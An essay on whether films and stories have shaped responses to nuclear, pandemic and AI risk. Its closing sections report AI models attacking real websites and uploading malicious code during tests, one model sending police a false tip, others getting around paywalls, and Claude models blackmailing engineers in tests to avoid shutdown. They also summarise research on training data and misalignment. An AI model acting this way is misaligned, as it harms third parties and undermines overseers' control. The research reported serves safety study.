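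Robert Kadlec, who directed the exercise, asked readers in his covering letter of 9 December 2019 to turn the solutions into written policies. Three weeks later the CDC learned of the outbreak in China, according to a report by the Democratic majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022). The report concluded that experts had warned about poor planning for decades, and that the Trump administration's initial response "did not reflect the severity of the crisis". Democrats had a political interest in that conclusion, but the *New York Times* had already made a similar finding, reported by HuffPost, that the administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, roughly twice as many as in the scenario.

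Four months was very little time for the administration to change the law or get $10 billion from Congress. But the need for preparation was known before 2019, and GAO's *Biodefense* (2021) notes that the main agencies had already developed a range of plans for biological emergencies.

The exercise may also have taught some wrong lessons, because it assumed the disease would be flu. In the scenario, the government has a stockpiled vaccine that doesn't match the new strain but can serve as a first dose, and some existing antiviral drugs work. Neither was true of COVID-19. The exercise also started on day 47, so the players skipped the early weeks of the outbreak. In 2020 those weeks went badly, partly because the CDC's first test kits were faulty and the virus spread largely undetected.

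Crimson Contagion had advantages that no film has. Many of the players worked for the organisations that would have to respond, and HHS wrote down what they learned. If even this exercise led to so little action, a film is less likely to prompt any, since most of its viewers have no authority to buy masks. The exercise may still have helped in ways that are hard to detect. The players were unsure whether the president could use the Stafford Act, the main disaster law, for a natural epidemic. Trump used it in March 2020, and officials who had discussed the question the previous August may have settled it faster.

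### The China Syndrome and Three Mile Island

*The China Syndrome*, the thriller that inspired *The Day After*, is reputed to have had much more dramatic effects. It opened in more than 600 American cinemas on 16 March 1979. In the plot, as summarised in Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a television reporter played by Jane Fonda witnesses a near-accident at a Californian nuclear plant. A supervisor who has discovered shoddy construction seizes the control room to warn the public, and police kill him. The title is an engineers' joke about an overheated reactor core that melts through the floor and keeps going towards China. A physicist in the film says that such an accident could make an area the size of Pennsylvania permanently uninhabitable.

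Supporters of nuclear power sent information packets to news organisations about *The China Syndrome*, and one utility executive said the film had "no scientific credibility". Twelve days after it opened, a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Krämer describes in *The Politics of Independence* how reporters used the film's title, story and images to explain the accident. On the third day, the *New York Post* declared that Jane Fonda, the film's star, was "at last shaping national policy".

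In a 2007 newspaper column, *The Jane Fonda Effect*, the journalist Stephen Dubner and the economist Steven Levitt blamed the film *The China Syndrome* for stoking a panic over the Three Mile Island accident, which had killed nobody. They wrote that the nuclear industry stopped expanding and the country kept building plants that burned coal and other fossil fuels, so Fonda might be one of the villains of global warming. They conceded that the industry was "already foundering" in 1979, but they gave this too little weight.

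Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, found that about 40% of American reactor cancellations came before 1979. Utilities ordered their last reactor in 1978 and eventually cancelled every one ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, which nearly doubles it in a decade. After the oil crises of the 1970s, growth fell to about 3%, which adds only a third. Utilities normally aim for 15–20% more capacity than peak demand requires, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then rose to about 20%, which particularly hurt plants that were expensive to build and took years to earn anything. Costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident in those years.

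Koomey and Hultman accept that new safety rules after the accident raised costs and delayed some reactors that were already under construction. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue that the accident mattered far more, because it turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American reactor fleet. Even if they are right, the accident would have happened without the film.

Opinion polls give little reason to credit the film with turning the public against nuclear power. Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviewed more than forty polls. In one series, supporters of building more plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point just after it. By January 1980 their lead had recovered to 12 points. In October 1978, five months before the film opened, 56% of people already opposed having a plant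 in their own community and 35% favoured it. Rankin, Melber and colleagues (1981), in *Nuclear Power and the Public*, screened about 230 surveys and found that acceptance of local plants had been falling since the early 1970s. Polls taken after the accident can't separate the film's effect from the accident's, but the accident alone could account for the sudden drop in support.

*The China Syndrome* may have made the accident at Three Mile Island more frightening by giving reporters a worst case to describe. This is the film's most plausible effect, and it came from its most misleading part. Supporters of nuclear power complained that the film made a China syndrome look inevitable once a core overheated. At Three Mile Island, the melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and little radiation escaped. The Los Angeles Times (1994) suggested that residents who drove away probably faced more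 danger on the road than they would have at home.

The film was more accurate about how an accident might begin. In the story, a stuck gauge misleads the operators. At Three Mile Island, no instrument showed the level of cooling water in the reactor, so the operators relied on other gauges, misread them and drained the core by mistake. The writer William Tucker argued that the film was good for nuclear power because it showed accurately what could go wrong, according to *The Favor Jane Fonda Did Nuclear Energy* (2008), a post on NEI Nuclear Notes, an industry group's blog. An operator who saw the film might well have checked the gauges, but the twelve days between its release and the accident were too few to refit a control room.

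If *The China Syndrome* did help to halt nuclear power, it also contributed to pollution from the coal burned instead. Lists of fiction's successes usually leave out such harms. People who credit Wells with Szilard's foresight seldom mention that Szilard also helped start the American bomb programme. Others credit *Contagion* with preparing its viewers, even though it made them worry too much about catching a virus from door handles.

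### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected to any use of stories as evidence about the future in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He complained that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, people usually brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They defended this by saying that nobody claimed the stories were true, but he thought stories could mislead even people who didn't believe them.

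One reason is that a good story and a good forecast have different requirements. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that films don't show humanity suddenly going extinct without warning. This may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it would be less fun to watch. A novelist also has to choose a single course of events, while a forecaster can give one outcome a 30% chance and another 20%.

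Yudkowsky argues that when a question has a huge number of possible answers, most of the evidence needed to answer it goes into finding the few that deserve attention. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely answers, each bit of evidence rules out half of those remaining, so 98 bits leave four and two more leave one. Someone who starts by asking whether AI will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has picked one specific answer without the evidence needed to single it out. The conversation then becomes an argument about that answer, and other ways an AI might think or behave never come up.

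Yudkowsky also noticed that people treat films almost like history. When he asked them to suppose that someone built a very intelligent AI, they replied, "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?"

Wei Dai (2010), in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, replied that a story can offer insight even if it provides little evidence. For Dai, the main kind of insight is a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should take seriously. A perfect reasoner would already have thought of every possibility, but real people overlook some, and a story can bring one of these to mind.

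These positions are compatible. Studios want suspense whether reactor accidents are common or rare, so a film about one is almost no evidence of how likely they are. A viewer who had put the odds at 1 in 1,000 should leave them there. But the film gives a viewer who had never thought about such an accident a reason to estimate the odds. A film made with expert advice may provide some evidence, though viewers usually can't tell which details the experts approved.

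Reagan and Clinton used stories roughly as Dai recommends, by taking a new possibility to someone who could check it. If Kevin Mitnick's account is right, his judge made the mistake Yudkowsky describes by treating *WarGames* as evidence.

A commenter on Dai's post objected that in a sane world people would get their ideas about the future from serious analysis of what could happen, not from whatever makes an entertaining plot. That would be better, but someone must first have done the analysis. A thriller was the best work Schelling could find on how an accidental war might start.

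The objection does expose a limit to Dai's argument, because writers choose dangers that make good plots. Someone who relies on thrillers for ideas will find many terrorists with stolen viruses but very few supply shortages. Crimson Contagion found that nobody was sure which department could give orders to which, or who would pay for the masks, and a studio probably wouldn't make a film about those problems.

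## What stories about AI have done so far

When Yudkowsky complained in 2007 that discussions of advanced AI kept turning to *The Terminator*, hardly any officials had to make decisions about AI. By 2023 many did. Since then, an American president has watched a thriller about a rogue AI in the months before he signed an order on the technology, and a vice-president has read a forecast written as a story. Campaigners had already made a short film to build support for a treaty.

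### Biden and Mission: Impossible

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 required leading AI developers to share safety test results with the government. It also told federal agencies to write testing standards and guidance on labelling AI-made content. On the day he signed it, Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* one weekend at Camp David. The film's villain, an AI called "the Entity", sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, watched it with Biden and said that if the president hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

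This is good evidence that Biden saw the film. Reed was in the room, gave his name and spoke within four months of the film's release, so he is a better witness than the anonymous adviser who linked Hancock to *Contagion*. But Reed said only that the film gave Biden more to worry about, and didn't connect it with anything in the order.

Biden was also worried about AI before the film opened in July. In June he had met campaigners in San Francisco and told them to take as long as they needed. Boak and O'Brien report that his science advisers discussed AI at two meetings and his Cabinet at two more. He saw fake images of himself and his dog, and heard software copy a voice from three seconds of speech. He thought the government had acted too late on social media and didn't want to repeat the mistake. Labour and civil rights groups, whose support he needed, were pressing him about harm AI was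 already doing.

Boak and O'Brien report that the labels came from those demonstrations. The Entity also fakes a voice in the film, but Biden had heard a real AI-generated imitation. The safety tests match the film more closely. The order applied to models that could pose serious risks, and it gave three examples: helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. The third describes the Entity fairly well. By then, though, the idea of an AI escaping control was already familiar without the film. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives had signed a public statement that AI might cause human extinction.

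Reed doesn't mention Biden asking a question like the one Reagan asked after *WarGames*, so there is no answer to look for in government files. The film Biden saw may have made him a little more impatient, though he was impatient already. Any effect it had through the executive order was also brief, since President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

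### The vice-president and AI 2027

In April 2025 the non-profit AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. It follows an American company and its Chinese rivals month by month as they move towards AI far more capable than people. Its lead author is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Rodriguez, who interviewed him for a podcast, says in the introduction that more than a million people read the scenario in its first few weeks. That figure may be too high, since a podcast host has some reason to repeat a flattering number, but the scenario certainly reached the White House.

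In May the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo (Douthat 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Soon afterwards Douthat interviewed JD Vance, who told him, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Vance said this publicly within weeks, and no one has found a similarly prompt statement from Hancock.

It's harder to say what Vance took from AI 2027. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critical essay, argues that readers mostly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China rather than unsafe AI, and cites Vance as an example. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A kinder reading is that the vice-president took the idea of a pause seriously, and that Washington had already been worried about China for more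 than a decade.

The more favorable reading overstates the scenario's influence, since Douthat brought up the pause. In February, two months before the scenario came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. His answer to Douthat is about what one would expect if he had never read *AI 2027*. He may have become more worried in private, but he named no decision that the scenario had changed.

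The plot does allow both lessons. The rivalry pushes the company to take risks with AI it doesn't understand, so a reader could conclude that the two countries should slow down together. But China is close behind throughout, so a reader already worried about China could conclude that America should hurry. The group's next major essay was harder to misread because it made a proposal, though probably fewer people finish a proposal than a story. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the essay called for delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040, with more openness from AI companies and power spread across more companies and countries.

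The date in the title caused a different problem. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that one of the scenario's creators had moved the forecast back, and that this angered Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, who felt misled. Marcus, a long-standing critic of such forecasts, had called the scenario "a work of fiction" and complained that people were building the world around a fantasy.

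That verdict was out of date by November 2026, when the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. All its forecasters now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed it down. An official who had set the scenario aside because its date slipped would have had to return to it. The date mattered less than that official supposed, because a government can use a scenario to find out who would have the power to stop a dangerous AI project without knowing when it will need to stop one. However, presenting a story as a forecast encourages readers to judge it by its accuracy.

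### Slaughterbots

No author could have counted on Vance or Biden reading or watching their work. The makers of *Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, wanted to reach diplomats and took the film to them. In it, a company unveils palm-sized drones that recognise a face, fly at it and set off a small explosive charge. Somebody then uses swarms of them for mass killing.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the idea for the short film *Slaughterbots* because of an earlier story, the *Terminator* films. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that he had attended a meeting on autonomous weapons with a very senior Defense Department official. The official said his experts had assured him there was no risk of such weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the AI in those films. Russell was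 worried instead about scale. Because the weapons need no pilots, their owner can kill more people just by buying more drones, in the way that software lets Google serve a billion customers without a billion employees. Russell thought that if the official had missed this, others probably had too.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, paid for the film. Russell showed it in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of a week of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2018), the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, calls the film "central" to press coverage of the talks. Davey (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reports about 60 million views by April 2018. That figure comes from the institute that funded the film, but even a tenth of it would be a large audience for an argument about arms control.

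The attention did not obviously persuade governments. Wareham lists when countries first called for a ban, and Davey adds the dates from the next round of talks.

| Talks | Countries newly calling for a ban |
|---|---|
| April 2016 | 5 |
| December 2016 | 5 |
| November 2017, when Russell showed the film | 3 |
| April 2018 | 4 |

Brazil and Iraq, two of the three countries that joined in November, announced their positions on the day of the screening, and governments rarely settle such a position in a few hours. Uganda followed four days later and could have seen the film, but there is no sign that the film was the reason. The four countries that joined in April, including China, had more time to be influenced. Still, the list had grown slightly faster before the film than after it.

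Campaigners were pressuring governments in other ways too. The press had taken up the subject a week before the screening, when more than 250 AI experts in Australia and Canada wrote to their prime ministers. In March 2018 Toby Walsh, who had introduced Russell's screening, led more than 50 researchers in a boycott of a South Korean university that planned an AI weapons laboratory with an arms company. Davey reports that in less than a week the university promised not to work on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Unlike a film seen by millions of strangers, the researchers made a specific demand of an institution that needed their goodwill.

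Some specialists thought the film misled people. Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, called it "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017), and thought its polish hid leaps of logic. Russell answered this kind of criticism in the *Bulletin* interview, saying that engineers already knew how to build every part and that a wartime crash programme would need less than two years. The salesman in the film boasts that nothing can stop the drones, but Russell said only that he knew of no effective countermeasure and that some of the relevant work was secret.

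Russell put the chance of a ban within ten years at less than even, and nine years later there is no ban. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional weapons whose 128 member states decide by consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in November 2026, opposition from powers including the United States and Russia kept the member states from opening negotiations on a binding treaty. The United States wanted voluntary rules, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. A group of government experts will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide after that whether to make it binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate.

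Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count at that conference. JURIST more cautiously describes the 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Either way, support has grown greatly since 2017, and *Slaughterbots* may have contributed in some countries. But the talks require consensus, so the film also had to persuade the United States and Russia, which opposed new law in 2017 and oppose a binding treaty now.

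The draft may offer a better test of the film's influence. Russell suggested in 2017 that a partial treaty might ban weapons that hunt people while allowing autonomy in submarines or air combat, where mass killing of civilians is less of a danger. If the experts draw that line because small drones can kill people in large numbers, the match with *Slaughterbots* would be fairly specific. A general duty to keep humans in control would be weaker evidence of its influence, because diplomats were discussing that before the film existed.

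### Killer robots and public opinion

Scharre has also wondered whether people would fear autonomous weapons at all if James Cameron had never made *The Terminator*. The Estonian defence think tank ICDS (2018) quotes him and argues that science fiction has influenced the public more than most researchers realise, usually for the worse.

Carpenter and Young tested part of this in a survey experiment published in 2018. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half the sample answered the questions about films first, so the robots were fresh in their minds when they were asked about the weapons. The researchers also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed people's answers.

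Neither the reminder nor the name made a significant difference across the sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other respondents were, and more opposed still if they had answered the film questions first. When respondents explained their views in their own words, they gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction.

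The link between watching and opposing could simply mean that people who already worry about technology like films about it. That explanation works less well for the reminder's effect on fans, because the researchers chose at random who got the reminder. Films do seem to influence fans' judgements when fans are reminded of them, although the fans were a small part of a modest sample. The null result for everyone else is also uncertain, because with about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a difference of five percentage points.

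The experiment doesn't settle Scharre's question either. By 2018 most Americans had known about killer robots for decades, and reminding them of *The Terminator* can't show what they would think if they had grown up without it. The films might have frightened the whole country in the 1980s, so that a reminder had no further effect. If so, more people would probably mention the films when explaining their fears, but people often forget where an idea came from.

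In a blog post on an earlier survey with the same result, Carpenter argued that campaigners were drawing on a fear people already had, not creating one. The label "killer robots" did seem to affect how the press covered the campaign. Similarly, *Slaughterbots* got journalists to write about the talks but had no visible effect on governments. For *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter also interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events, because scholars who claim that fiction affects policy rarely observe the process directly.

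Later research makes the public's opposition look less firm. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a 2026 paper on an experiment in several countries, notes that surveys often find people oppose these weapons, but that answers in American experiments depend on the context. Many of those experiments described strikes on terrorists, which may have raised approval. If a sentence about the target can change someone's answer, a film about drones killing students and one about drones stopping a bomber might push the same viewer in opposite directions. Popular culture has many stories of both kinds. PRIO's *Can Videogames Shape Public Understandings of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence?* looked at military games such as *Call of Duty*, in which millions of players encounter machines that choose their own targets, and concluded that their influence on how people understand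 such weapons "has its limits".

This evidence all concerns weapons, and there is less evidence on loss of control. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, with more than 10,000 participants, raised people's concern about catastrophe, but they used news headlines rather than stories. The result shows that a few words can change how people see the risk, at least for a few minutes. It is uncertain whether a story would have a larger effect, and it isn't encouraging that the *Contagion* clip taught people slightly less than the Red Cross video. An experiment on AI would need to compare people who saw a story, people who saw a plain account of the same danger, and people who saw neither. Researchers would also have to ask about particular laws, because viewers of *The Day After* became more worried without changing their minds about policy.

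### The AI Doc

In March 2026, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin were promoting *The AI Doc*, a documentary directed by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell. The directors interviewed people who build AI and people who fear it, including the heads of leading AI companies. Because the film is a documentary, viewers don't have to wonder whether a screenwriter invented the danger. But the interviewees disagree about how serious the danger is, so viewers still have to decide whom to believe, and may well side with those they already agreed with.

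The film opened in American cinemas that month. Researchers could measure opinion before and after *The Day After* because it aired in a single broadcast, but people saw this film at different times. People who buy a ticket to a documentary about AI are also usually interested in the subject beforehand, and nobody seems to have published a survey comparing them with similar people who didn't see the film. Ticket sales would show how many people the film reached, but not whether it changed their opinions.

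Its political effect is equally uncertain. The clearest sign of one would be a legislator using the film to argue for a particular bill, as members of Congress did with *WarGames*.

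## The argument from nuclear and pandemic stories to AI

Supporters of *The AI Doc* argue mainly from precedent. In an April 2026 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Tristan Harris told the writer Sam Harris that limits on AI can come either after a disaster, which he called a "Chernobyl", or because people see where the technology is heading and act first. Tristan Harris hopes *The AI Doc* will help people act first, as he thinks *The Day After* did with nuclear weapons. He had turned to public presentations in 2023 because specialists' policy papers weren't leading to action. His account of the precedent is generous to *The Day After* and includes the supposed White House message to Nicholas Meyer, which Meyer has called a myth.

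*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a feature film about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The story would begin in 2025 with clumsy chatbots and build so slowly that the world ends only in the last few minutes, to give viewers a feeling for exponential growth. The film is meant to frighten viewers into pushing legislators to require safety testing, and the post suggests that China might negotiate if it saw that Americans were really afraid. It cites *The Day After*, two climate films and *Slaughterbots* as precedents, and credits *Slaughterbots* with "subsequent regulations", although the United Nations talks have still produced no binding rules.

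The same post tells film-makers to forget *The Terminator* entirely. skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view, arguing that such films and the serious worry about AI share two ideas, that AI may become more powerful than people and that it may not share their goals. Skynet, the AI in *The Terminator*, doesn't hate humanity, although campaigners often say that real AI risk is nothing like the film because a real AI wouldn't hate us. Skynet attacks because its operators try to switch it off, and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew for much the same reason. skluug thinks that denying the resemblance is dishonest and confuses listeners, who then hear AI risk described in a way that sounds exactly like the film.

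None of these advocates sets out the whole argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Some stories improved the response to a catastrophic risk.
2. They did so by giving people who could act a specific and roughly correct picture of the danger.
3. AI risk resembles nuclear and pandemic risk in the respects that matter.
4. Stories that would do the same for AI exist, or somebody can make them.

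### Have stories helped before?

One good case is enough to show that some stories helped. President Clinton's questions about *The Cobra Event* led to a meeting with scientists within six months, and Szilard probably began to worry about atomic war sooner because he had read Wells.

These effects are small, and the examples leave out a long list of stories that changed nothing. Asking a question sooner doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, and Szilard's foresight also led him to push for the bomb. These objections don't refute the premise that some stories helped, but they limit what it can support. Even if it's true, a funder still doesn't know how likely the next story is to help.

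Advocates could reply that even a small chance of helping is a reason to make a film if it earns back its costs and is unlikely to do harm. I think this is the right way to defend the premise, though it is much more modest than claiming that *The Day After* changed history.

### Reaching people who can act

In the best-documented cases, a story gave someone with authority a possibility specific enough for experts to check. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2022), describes how much depends on who gets the information. Its example doesn't involve fiction. British scientists sent their findings on the atomic bomb to the United States, where Lyman Briggs, the head of the American programme, filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence,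 a leading American physicist, about the results, and the two of them took the case to Washington.

Harris and the blockbuster proposal instead rely on a mass audience that feels the same alarm. Surveys of *The Day After*'s viewers give little support to that idea, since they thought more about nuclear war but hardly changed their views on policy.

Harris has a better explanation than alarm for how a film can influence people. He told the Center for Humane Technology that a film can create common knowledge, meaning that people know about a danger and know that everyone else does too. Someone who worries about AI may keep quiet at home because their family talks only about how useful it is. If they have all seen the same film, the worry is easier to raise. The 1983 surveys can't rule this out, because they asked people for their own opinions, not what they thought others believed.

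But nobody has shown that it happened, either. A documentary that people see in cinemas over several weeks creates less common knowledge than a broadcast that half the country's adults watch on one night. Viewers can also share a mistake as easily as a fact, as the fear of contaminated surfaces in *Contagion* suggests.

### How AI differs from the earlier risks

Ord wrote his history of the bomb for people developing technologies such as AI, but he warned them in the introduction not to expect events to repeat themselves. He noted that AI is not a weapon, that the world was not on the brink of total war, and that companies would probably do much of the work that governments had done in the 1940s. He recommended treating the bomb's history as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", which might suggest dangers and strategies that people would otherwise miss. In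 2022 Ord also hoped that AI would avoid an arms race like the one that drove the bomb's development, but that difference has since shrunk. Harris now calls the race between AI developers "the only story that matters".

The earlier stories also followed real events. The nuclear films of the Cold War came after Hiroshima, and *Contagion* came after SARS. Ord's favourite example, which skluug quotes from an interview, is that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped build support for tracking asteroids, but even then people had already seen news of a comet hitting Jupiter. Ord was not optimistic about repeating that success with other risks. Wells did write before anyone had built an atomic bomb, but Szilard is the only decision-maker he is known to have influenced.

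In the podcast, Harris answers that everyone in 1983 knew what the bomb looked like but hadn't faced what a nuclear war would do to them. That fairly describes what *The Day After* added, but it weakens the comparison with AI. The film only had to make people feel something they already believed, while a film about losing control of AI first has to convince them of the danger.

Loss of control also has no obvious image like the mushroom cloud, and Daniel Kwan said that one "could make a million movies" about AI. *The AI Doc* instead centres on its directors, who were both expecting their first child. The danger is also easy to misunderstand. skluug describes a *Vox* article about scenarios by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems seek influence. The journalist took "influence" to mean persuading people, but Christiano meant power in general, such as control of the military.

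The lack of an image may matter less than Kwan fears. The bombers in *Red Alert* never destroy a city, but Schelling still learned from the novel because its plot was a sequence of decisions he could examine one by one. A gradual loss of control would also involve many decisions, such as which systems to connect and who should check them.

Disagreement among experts is a more serious difference. When Reagan asked General Vessey about *WarGames*, he got an answer within a week. If a president asked whether an AI could escape human control, the answer would depend on whom he asked. Sam Harris suspects that some of the people who aren't worried are lying and that others have a financial reason not to look. That may be true of some, but it is a poor general reply when the unworried include Yann LeCun, one of the scientists who created the technology. A better reply is that experts can be wrong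 together, as Rutherford was about atomic energy. Harris points out that Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of the field, took little interest in these concerns for years and is now among the most worried. This gives a president a reason to keep asking, but no way to know which expert to believe.

Companies also make many of the decisions about AI. Netflix Junkie's *'The AI Doc' 2026 Draws Inspiration from 'The Day After'* (2026) quotes Harris's complaint that eight future trillionaires are deciding humanity's future without answering to it. A film gains little from having so few people to reach, because they don't need it to tell them about the danger. *The AI Doc*'s producer Ted Tremper, whose team interviewed three of the five chief executives it wanted, says they are all on record that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Each can reasonably fear that a company that slows down alone will lose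 to its rivals, and a more vivid warning doesn't solve that problem. Common knowledge might help if it led voters to demand rules for all the companies at once, but that depends on public opinion, where the precedents are weakest.

### Real incidents to check stories against

AI has still had no event comparable to Hiroshima, but by 2026 writers had real incidents to draw on. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that several of Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public library of Python software, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website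 in four separate runs.

The mistake doesn't excuse all of this. Anthropic edited the record of one test to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models kept to the exercise, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid evidence or worked together.

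Anthropic's October report on unintended model actions added stranger cases. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, which claimed to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy things or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Other models exploited flaws in outside servers or got around restrictions on data that the owners charged for. Moon's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into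 government websites* (2026) reports that some of the sites belonged to governments. Anthropic switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

Of the stories about AI, *AI 2027* probably comes closest to these events. AI Futures Project, which created it, quotes a passage in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* in which a fictional system called Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and treats everything else as "an annoying constraint". That fits a model that gets around a paywall to finish its work. But Agent-4 also plots to make its successor loyal to itself, and Anthropic found no comparable scheme in the cybersecurity tests. The Entity in *Mission: Impossible* resembles these events even less than Agent-4 does.

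The incidents strengthen the case for AI stories somewhat, because film-makers can now point to real examples of models acting on real systems in ways their developers didn't intend. But the incidents aren't evidence that people could lose control altogether, since Anthropic could cut off the models' internet access. They also point to lapses in human oversight, a less dramatic danger than an AI breaking out. Nobody had checked the connection in the cybersecurity tests, and Philadelphia's police complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip.

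### Telling the story without a villain

An enemy is easier to film than a system that goes wrong while doing its job. skluug observes that the machines in *The Terminator* never do anything especially clever, probably because there would be no film if the humans stood no chance.

Some commenters on the blockbuster proposal offer better ideas. One thinks an AI that is only trying to follow its instructions might be scarier than an evil one, and notes that nobody has filmed the "paperclip maximiser", a thought experiment in which an AI with the goal of making paperclips destroys everything else to make more. Another suggests a plot like *Groundhog Day*, in which a character keeps going back to try different ways of preventing the disaster. This would partly meet Yudkowsky's objection that a story can follow only one course of events, but viewers will still come away with one answer if every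 attempt ends in extinction.

*Contagion* is good evidence that a film can work without a central villain. The virus has no motives, and much of the drama comes from officials who must make decisions with too little information. A story about AI could work the same way.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to making such a film. One commenter doubted that AI safety funders could afford a blockbuster, but another pointed out that studios normally pay for films and that at least two thrillers about misaligned AI were already in production. Specialists could probably do more good by advising on those, as Lipkin did on *Contagion*, than by financing their own.

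### Fiction in the training data

A film about hostile AI might also do harm that a film about nuclear war can't, because it could influence how AI systems behave. Companies train language models on text that includes decades of stories about AI turning on people. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model learns from such text that AI systems deceive people or resist shutdown, and then behaves that way itself. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher who studies the idea, told Transformer in *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", but that the mechanism was probably real.

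Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained four versions of a fairly small model from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. They then gave each version thousands of scenarios with a choice of two actions, one of them misaligned, such as secretly making a successor loyal to itself. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

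| Training text | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on what people write about AI seems to make a model somewhat worse, and training on good examples makes it much better. But this is only indirect evidence about fiction, because the filter removed articles and research as well as stories, and the added documents were a similar mixture. The harm from the bad examples also didn't last through the kind of further training that companies use to make a model helpful and safe. Afterward, the version with added bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the version trained on ordinary text.

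Larger models have given mixed results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model similar to the company's o4-mini on some of the same documents. The training changed its answers to multiple-choice questions like those in the table, but had no consistent effect in more realistic conversations and tasks. In conversation, versions trained on good examples and versions trained on bad ones both did at least as well as one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that training on any documents about alignment may have made the subject more salient to the model.

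The strongest evidence that stories affect how AI behaves comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude models had blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid shutdown. They concluded that the model had treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fallen back on expectations it had most likely learned from science fiction. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result fits the theory that science fiction caused the blackmail, but doesn't prove it.

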